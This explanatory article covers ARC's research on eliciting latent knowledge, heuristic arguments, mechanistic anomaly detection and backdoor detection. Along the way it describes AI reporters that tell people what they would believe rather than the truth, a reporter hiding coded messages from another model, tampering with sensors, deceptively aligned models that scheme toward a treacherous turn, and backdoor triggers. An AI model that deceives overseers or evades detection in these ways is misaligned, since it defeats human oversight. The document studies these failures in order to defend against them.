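# The Alignment Research Center blog: latent knowledge and heuristic arguments

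## ARC and its argument by counterexample: the latent knowledge report

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment and publishes it on its blog. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Christiano is executive director, though *Jacob Hilton*, an undated biography from the research training programme MATS, gives that title to Hilton. Christiano says he has also been technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

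Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given ARC over $260,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. That November it recommended another $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC also asks for donations on its site.

Besides research, the blog has published hiring posts, in December 2021, early 2022 and June 2023. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) launched a contest there to improve ARC's algorithms for estimating a network's average output, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. A separate part of ARC's site hosted posts by ARC Evals, a project that tested what language models could do unaided. Beth Barnes wrote there in 2023 about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, according to the dated list in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The project is now METR, an independent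 organisation.

ARC uses "alignment" to mean training AI systems to be helpful and honest, so that they do not try to manipulate or deceive the people they work for. This is difficult because of how developers make these systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers repeatedly run it on examples, compute a score (the loss) for how bad its outputs are, and use gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that reach the same answers by entirely different computations have the same loss, and the developers do not choose which one they get.

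### The vault

ARC announced its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in the December 2021 post *ARC's first technical report*. The report is about a case where that lack of choice matters a great deal. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many actuators that can stop a thief when used in the right combinations. Those combinations are too complicated for people to work out, so an AI operates the vault.

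The core of this AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

But people are rating the footage, and they care about the diamond. Some action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce perfect-looking footage. Adding cameras helps only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them, and Christiano and colleagues would rather not have people keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

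If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its computation must somewhere account for the hack. In that sense, the predictor "knows" about it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its human trainers cannot check.

The obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Because trainers can't label the cases that fool them, they label easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope that the reporter keeps answering truthfully in harder cases.

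To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. One can use it to compute the probability of each value given one's observations. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters are then possible.

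- The direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. To find the diamond, it goes through the points in space and checks which human category the diamond's position falls under.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage (past and predicted) from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

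Whenever people can label a case correctly, what happened matches what a viewer would believe. Both reporters therefore give the same answers on the whole training set and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and no labels exist for those cases. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so gets the lower loss.

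### Builder and breaker

That was one round of what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, meaning a conceivable way for the predictor and the human to work. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. If the builder can show that the scenario is incoherent, or that training would find the good reporter, the breaker has to think of another scenario. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

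The breaker's counterexample counts only if the question is about something concrete that the model understands, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong, as when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The builder must also keep the computation for training with the reporter only a little above that for training without it, since developers in a hurry would otherwise leave the reporter out.

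A natural next step is to improve the labels by having the person who operates the vault try to fool other people and then label the footage, since the operator knows which trick was used. But a human simulator that searches for every trick a human could think of will match those labels. Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach the operator new science. This might take far more resources than are available, because gradient descent may find predictive knowledge more efficiently than any process that also explains it. (Christiano and colleagues compare a future AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does.) The final proposal is for people to adopt the most predictive Bayes net there is, but that net may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching two such different pictures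 of the world ontology identification, and they devote the rest of their effort to it.

### Penalties on the reporter

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps a penalty on some property of their internals can. Training would then minimise *L* + *λR*, where *L* is the error on labelled questions, *R* is the penalty, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Since *L* is the same for both reporters, the builder needs an *R* that is always smaller for the direct translator.

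Penalizing complexity looks like a good way to favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain the entire human model of the world and a method for reasoning with it, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's size depends only on the human, so it stays fixed, but the definitions can get longer without any obvious limit as the predictor's model moves from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. Eventually the translator is more complex than the simulator. The builder can try training a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator has to define only a few concepts, but with a big enough predictor even those definitions outgrow the whole human model. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic and could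 not be scaled up forever, but they point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation hard.

Penalising computation time does better. To answer even one question, the human simulator must do inference in the human's whole Bayes net, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Looking these up may be slow in a predictor with 10^13 variables, but the saving from reuse may also grow with the predictor, so a bigger predictor is no longer enough to defeat the proposal. The breaker must also assume that the training questions never require very hard inference. Impossible problems, such as reading an encrypted message, don't help the builder, because neither reporter can solve them. The builder needs a training set full of problems that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little.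 Christiano and colleagues leave the search for one open, but consider it more promising than any approach before it.

ARC also tries penalizing the reporter according to how far into the predictor's computation it has to read. A translator can stop once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas a simulator needs the finished footage. The counterexample is a very competent robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either what is true or what people will believe will answer at this point that the diamond is safe, which is wrong if he then steals it.

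Another penalty is for inconsistency, which people look for by running the reporter on many inputs and comparing its answers. If two scenarios are nearly identical, and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where a viewer could spot it, something is wrong. The human simulator handles each input separately, so this check can catch it. The breaker can upgrade it to a reporter that works out which answers would look consistent under whatever checks people are able to apply. This counts against the strategy only if a consistent set of false answers exists and finding it takes less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that both conditions can hold, because the computation needed to look consistent depends mostly on the human model and need not grow with the predictor, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

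A good counterexample in the builder-breaker game shows, without an experiment, that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, and it often shows this for a whole class of strategies at once. It doesn't show how probable the failure is. Whether gradient descent would find the human simulator in a given network is an empirical question, and the game is designed to proceed without answering it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this drawback on its home page, where it says the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". A run of broken proposals also doesn't show that ELK is impossible. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year.

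### The prize

ARC then invited other people to be the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples published so far. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. The winners included Hilton, who later became ARC's executive director. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he had not sat on ARC's board.

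The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported 197 proposals in its final results in March 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much people's proposals would converge. The table lists the main families of proposals.

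| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed and describes any world that fits the footage |
| Penalise a reporter if one can easily adapt it to predict human behaviour | A scrambled human simulator, which nobody can adapt, may still be simpler than translation |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers about things the footage leaves open |
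| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | The predictor may store sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter may read | Working out what people will believe can take less reading than working out the truth |
| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, and check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the edit and invents a plausible story around it |
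| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | The predictor may add a second way of predicting, for which a human simulator is the simpler addition |

The last family is close to a view that ARC attributes to many machine learning researchers, that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. One of the stranger entries had the predictor hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning, on the theory that the model could do useful work only if it was given an accurate description of the world. ARC answered that the reporter could instead describe a room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The human model would work out what the computer does next, and its picture of the world would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

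Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor, and ARC says so in several of them. If real networks turn out to store facts about diamonds in a form that is easy to read off, many of the counterexamples in the table will no longer be convincing. Otherwise, cleverer versions of the same proposals are unlikely to help.

### Objections

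An obvious objection to the assumption about Bayes nets is that no large network reasons so neatly. Christiano and colleagues reply that a test case need only be possible. If a predictor could work that way, a strategy meant for every predictor must work on it too. This reply is sound given their goal. They add that a messier predictor would probably make honest reporting harder, but this is a guess.

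So the real disagreement is over whether to aim for a method that works in the worst case. ARC does so because a method that works on human-level systems may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it, and because simple imagined cases are quicker to work through than experiments. A more optimistic reader might expect ELK to turn out easy in practice, or expect weaker and safer AIs to solve it before it becomes serious. ARC had met nobody who thought ELK would be a real problem and was content to leave it unsolved. A reader who holds either optimistic view will find the counterexamples interesting but not very alarming, and the builder-breaker game cannot change that reader's mind because it does not address probabilities.

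In the comments on the prize results, Mark Xu wrote that a full worst-case solution was still plausible ("maybe 1/3rd chance?") and that ARC would probably not relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why it could not be solved. A commenter objected that this was a mistake. Training data generally leave a model underdetermined, the commenter argued, so picking out the right one requires some structural assumption, and a method that must work for every possible model cannot make any. ARC already agreed that behaviour is not enough to identify an honest reporter, which is why its penalties look at a reporter's internals. The remaining dispute is whether any internal property favours honesty in every predictor, and the penalties tried so far give the commenter some support.

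An entrant in the same thread disputed a verdict, and the exchange shows how informal the game can be. His proposal was to train a generator that takes a question *Q* and an answer *A* and models which internal states *z* of the predictor go with them. One then answers new questions by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *Q*) · *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

A generator that treats the answer "a diamond" as true only has to represent a diamond. One that treats it as a human belief must also represent all the other worlds in which a person would say the same. That takes more computation, so a penalty on computation should favour the honest version. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the entry, and offered a counterexample in which the generator runs the human model forward and fills in the rest of the predictor's state at random. The entrant answered that random filling would model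 the state terribly, which his loss would measure. ARC then said that details missing from the proposal could lead to totally different behaviour. Christiano and colleagues hold that one can always make a strategy or a counterexample more precise when it matters, but here it took several exchanges just to agree on what the proposal was.

### After the contest

Experimenters have worked on a more modest version of the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes work building on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks inside a language model for a signal that treats a statement and its negation as opposites, without human labels for which is true. The method resembles the inconsistency penalty, and the same worry applies, since what a person would believe is also mostly consistent under negation. Success on today's models would support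 the hope that ELK is easy in practice, but it would not resolve the worst case.

ARC had expected that by the end of 2022 it would either have made significant progress or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. That November it published a paper on what looked like a different question, how to reason about quantities one cannot prove things about. ARC called this central to its approach to ELK. Its idea was that if one could explain why a network behaves as it does, one could also notice when the network produces a normal-looking output for some other reason, as it would with a tampered camera. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. By June 2026 it was "mostly on the back burner", as Winer put it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), while ARC worked on the explanations themselves.

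## Heuristic arguments: what ARC counts as an explanation

ARC's favourite of the unfinished ideas in its latent knowledge report was to ask why the predictor's footage is so consistent, with every camera showing the same diamond from its own angle. During 2022 ARC moved almost all its effort to this idea. The new plan relies on the assumption that real safety and tampering produce good footage by different routes inside the predictor, rather than on a penalty that favours the direct translator. ARC still needed a definition of "explanation" to use this plan.

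Proof is too strict a standard for explanation. If a predictor works like a physics simulation, nobody expects to prove from its weights that a diamond in the vault now will probably still be there a second later. ARC wanted a weaker kind of argument that is still based on the structure of a computation, not just extrapolated from its past outputs. Mathematicians already reason this way informally.

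### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with a simple rule. If one has estimates of the averages of *X* and *Y* but knows nothing about how they are related, one guesses that

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] · E[*Y*]

and revises the guess when somebody points out a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the rule in nearly this form, and the paper's aim is to make it precise enough for a computer to apply.

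The paper's main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 2. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, which is 1 in 13.8 when *N* is a million. If *x* being prime and *x* + 2 being prime are independent events, both are prime with probability 1/ln² *N*, so there should be about 5,240 pairs below a million.

But the events are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 10,480. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, neither would be a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases. The true fraction is 1/3, so multiplying by 3/4 lowers the estimate to about 7,860. The correction for 5 is a factor of 15/16, and the corrections for larger primes are smaller. All these corrections together bring the estimate to about 6,920.

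The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because the formula treats every number as if it were near a million, although smaller numbers are prime more often. Using 1/ln *x* for each *x* gives about 8,250.

The rule can also fail badly. When applied to pairs *x* and *x* + 1, it again predicts about 5,240 pairs of primes below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one number in each pair is even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. The "probability 1" accounts for chance, but not for the possibility of an unnoticed relation between the numbers.

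Christiano and colleagues still think the rule works in many cases. They estimated, from a random sample of Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

### What a heuristic estimator must do

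A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression *X* for some quantity and a set of heuristic arguments *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(*X*, *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ). It takes a set because one argument may undermine another. A proof checker, by comparison, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid.

ARC later gave a small example in which the quantity is a sum of twenty digits. With no arguments, the estimator guesses 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. An argument showing that one digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that a second digit is 4 lowers it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, one for each digit, the estimate is exact.

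The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*) = *a*Ẽ(*X*) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*), given the same arguments.
- For any proof that *X* ≥ 0, there is a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate alone.
- So does repeating or reordering arguments.
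- If no argument gives a reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, then Ẽ(*XY*) = Ẽ(*X*)Ẽ(*Y*).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple candidates for the estimator fail quickly. Suppose the arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything more about them. The best bounds on *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each. These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

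The paper suggests practicing on Boolean circuits by estimating how often a circuit of AND, OR and similar gates outputs 1 on random inputs. One method is to presume that the inputs to each gate are independent and calculate probabilities gate by gate. In the paper's three-input example, the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each earlier gate has an estimated 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so the method gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true answer is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and so tend to agree. Tracking correlations between gates can fix such errors, but the paper's best general method sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

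The list does not require that more arguments always improve the estimate, though a reader might expect it to. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A valid proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* both happen to be −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually do so, which is a problem because ARC hopes to use the tool on untrustworthy models.

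### Is the diamond on camera for the usual reason?

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in the same month as the paper, describes how explanations could help with the vault.

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Explain why the predictor so often forecasts footage of a safe diamond, using only its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. "We trained it to match reality" doesn't count, because the weights alone determine what the predictor does.
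3. When the predictor forecasts such footage for a new plan, check whether the same explanation covers it.

Suppose the explanation is that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation doesn't apply because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. This is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to recreate the same arrangement.

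A realistic explanation would include many reasons for the footage to look right, and tampering could be among them, since even careful trainers can't be certain their data contains none. ARC therefore picks a number *ε* larger than the probability of tampering in training. It considers every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour in training, and if any such part fails to account for the new case, ARC treats the case as suspect. This works only with some limit on how one may divide up an explanation. Otherwise one could flag any new case by picking a rare feature of it and dropping every part of the explanation that involves that feature.

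ARC hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Xu, described the research as looking for strange things happening inside networks, in the hope of a warning before a "treacherous turn". A detector would have to pick up the change from answers that vary with the model's beliefs about the world, as in training, to answers that vary with its strategy.

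The serious weakness is false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, the diamond was always safe because nobody touched it. When the AI later stops a real robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this just as it would flag a hacked camera. When Christiano (2022) also posted *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter called Vaniver objected that the typical important case is wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

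ARC's proposed fix uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, any explanation of both readings has to include the diamond's presence, so it also explains why they agree. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, an explanation can account for each reading by the tampering with that sensor, without explaining why the readings agree. ARC thought this was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

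### Gliders

ARC also worked through a toy example in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

Suppose some scientists don't know these rules and see only two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. It actually does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings. They don't know that the model does this by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the game.

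Treating every cell as independent does not explain the pattern. A better argument follows a chain of events: a glider forms by chance in the right place, passes A, meets no debris and reaches B. In ARC's rough calculation, this gives a rate of about 0.004%, forty times the rate for independent sensors but still too low. To classify a new case, one checks whether those events happened. If they did, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise, it was a coincidence or something else.

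False alarms also occur in this example. A "glider gun" is a larger pattern that emits a stream of gliders. These are real gliders, but the method would flag them as anomalies because the argument assumed that gliders form at random. The scientists therefore have an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. The example is clean because checking the explanation means looking up particular cells, but no one knows how to do the equivalent for a general heuristic argument.

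### Can one find explanations, and do they differ?

Even with a perfect definition, someone has to find the explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers whether this takes much more computation than finding the model. One could search for both together during training if the explanation were never bigger than the model, but sometimes it is. The rules of the game of life fit in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining some correlation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. In this case, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should still find the pattern, because the pattern matters only if it turns up often enough in the simulation. ARC concluded that finding explanations efficiently was plausible, with no clear counterexample, but called it the main technical risk of the plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still put the odds of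 this working at less than 50-50.

A more basic worry is that two mechanisms might be clearly different even though no efficient test could distinguish them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its best hard case from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether *n* is prime by picking a random *a* and testing whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors except 1, while 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each of its prime factors minus one) all divide 560 by coincidence.

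Better tests separate the two kinds of number, so this isn't a counterexample. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had better ones, and nothing in the Fermat test suggests them. A network could similarly have a good way of predicting what cameras show but no way of telling a real face from a faked one. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms known to be inseparable. Even so, Christiano put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of the claim that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable being both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

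If no efficient test exists, training an honest reporter fails as well, even with perfect labels, because gradient descent has no such test to learn. Human-readable interpretability would fail for the same reason. So this is a risk for nearly every approach to the problem, though ARC also sketched ways around it, such as making it harder to fool the sensors than to do the task.

### Counting surprise

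The six properties concern the estimator. They don't settle which of two explanations is better. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Hilton wrote in June 2024, proposes a score in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of an explanation is the number of things in it that just happened to work out, and the surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is. Hilton's example is a random-looking eight-input circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

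| What one has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND in one half always matches OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip and carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so noticing the gate adds one bit to the explanation but cuts each output's surprise to log₂(4/3) bits. Including the pattern of NOT gates adds another 15 bits, one for each pair of matching wires. The pattern makes the two inputs to the last gate slightly anticorrelated, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125% and reduces the total surprise by just over 15 bits.

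The last observation takes seven bits to specify, one for each pair of gates. It shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and a statement OR its negation is always true. Hilton had built the circuit by making a random top half and copying it in negated form, so no better explanation should exist.

By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of facts that a network has memorised, as long as there is no shorter one. But the bit counts depend on a starting assumption. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and with more types of gate the count would be higher. ARC has conceded that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that it is an obstacle to a formal definition.

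### Proofs and scrubbing

The same post compares heuristic explanations with work on compact proofs, which ARC supported. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but takes the longest proof, while the shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a better bound for their length, which supports the intuition that a short proof is a good explanation.

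When an explanation leaves out incidental interactions between parts of a network, a proof must assume the worst about each one, and these allowances add up until the bound is barely informative. A heuristic explanation instead estimates these interactions, presuming they are unrelated unless someone points out a pattern. For the transformer in the compact proofs work, ARC reports estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. These estimates can be wrong in either direction, whereas the proved bounds are guaranteed to hold. ARC accepts this risk because it considers guarantees for large networks unworkable.

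In causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, an explanation is a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Researchers test it by replacing the internal values that supposedly don't matter with values from other inputs, then measuring how much of the behaviour remains. If the hypothesis leaves out something that matters, performance drops. The method can therefore be used on real networks now, but because it relies on samples, it can easily miss a mechanism that almost never operates. In 2022 ARC thought that causal scrubbing could play the same role in its plan as heuristic arguments and would meet similar difficulties.

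### Matolcsi's objections

By October 2024, when Hilton published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC mainly wanted to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection and for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. A commenter wanted a less ambitious project that would improve the assumptions behind existing analyses of models rather than aim at a universal theory. ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far and admitted that its reply did not fully rebut the central concern.

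Another critic, David Matolcsi, was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left sceptical of its research agenda and wrote three posts explaining why. Hilton (2025) recommended them on ARC's own blog in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's main complaint about anomaly detection was false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. Nothing like this happened in training, and he doubted that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defense but exclude a hacked camera. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly unfamiliar drill. His colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, though he noted that without an algorithm it is hard to say what they disagree about.

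ARC's answer was that tampering is fragile. Removing half of the AI's actions from a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal, whereas removing half from an honest defence may lose the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Matolcsi thought this clever but saw several problems. If a robber attacks the cameras, removing half of an honest defence also leaves them showing different things. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, there may be no half-finished version to find. He also couldn't see what heuristic explanations added to the idea, since one could delete actions without them. The robber case seems especially damaging, because protecting cameras is part of the job of a vault's AI, and ARC had no solution to it.

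His objection about deceptive alignment is simpler. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power. When it later turns on people, it is in a sense still acting for its usual reason.

An ARC researcher, replying to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), listed false positives among the objections that worried him most, and said that Christiano still thought they could be resolved. The researcher thought the best case for the work was that a theory of heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the two planned uses changed. That is a reasonable research bet, but it does not answer the objection about false positives.

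In 2026 ARC gave a firmer reply in the same thread. It had previously said that some facts about a network's computation might have no explanation, which raised the worry that "the model tells the truth" could be one of them. It now holds that everything purely computational has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world need to come from data. ARC also conceded that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one, and that its methods could not rule this out. The new position on explanation is easier to prove wrong, but it doesn't address how to tell a good new reason from a bad one.

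In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The detectors relied on statistical differences from training, so the results are better evidence about the practical version of the idea than about ARC's version.

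Winer's June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He wrote that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still believes that explanations will let developers train models on the causes of good-looking results, but he says ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

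## Theorems and conjectures: backdoors, coincidences and sampling

Mechanistic anomaly detection is still too vague for theorems, but ARC has proved several about the related problem of detecting when an input triggers a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and as before on nearly all others.

### The backdoor game

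*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class *F* of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all circuits up to some size.

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
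4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick two functions that rarely disagree and an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. Choosing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry between the two functions.

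With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of *F*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in *F* can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · *ε*))

where Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender wins almost every time against a backdoor that changes far fewer than one input in 1,000.

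Smaller backdoors are easier to catch. The defender trains a fresh model on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote on the given input. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, the defender flags the input. A sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs has at most a one in five chance of including any on which *f* and *f\** disagree, so a smaller *ε* allows bigger samples, and the vote then predicts more reliably what the original function would have answered.

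This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. They also show that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that one can efficiently rewrite circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

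The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The key can be "punctured" at the trigger, so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the function's output at the trigger. The attacker builds a circuit from the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer at the trigger, and scrambles the circuit. A defender with limited time can do only negligibly better than guessing.

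Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. These make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs, if inputs are equally likely. If the trees disagree on very few inputs, one of the two leaves must be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a tree of modest size, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

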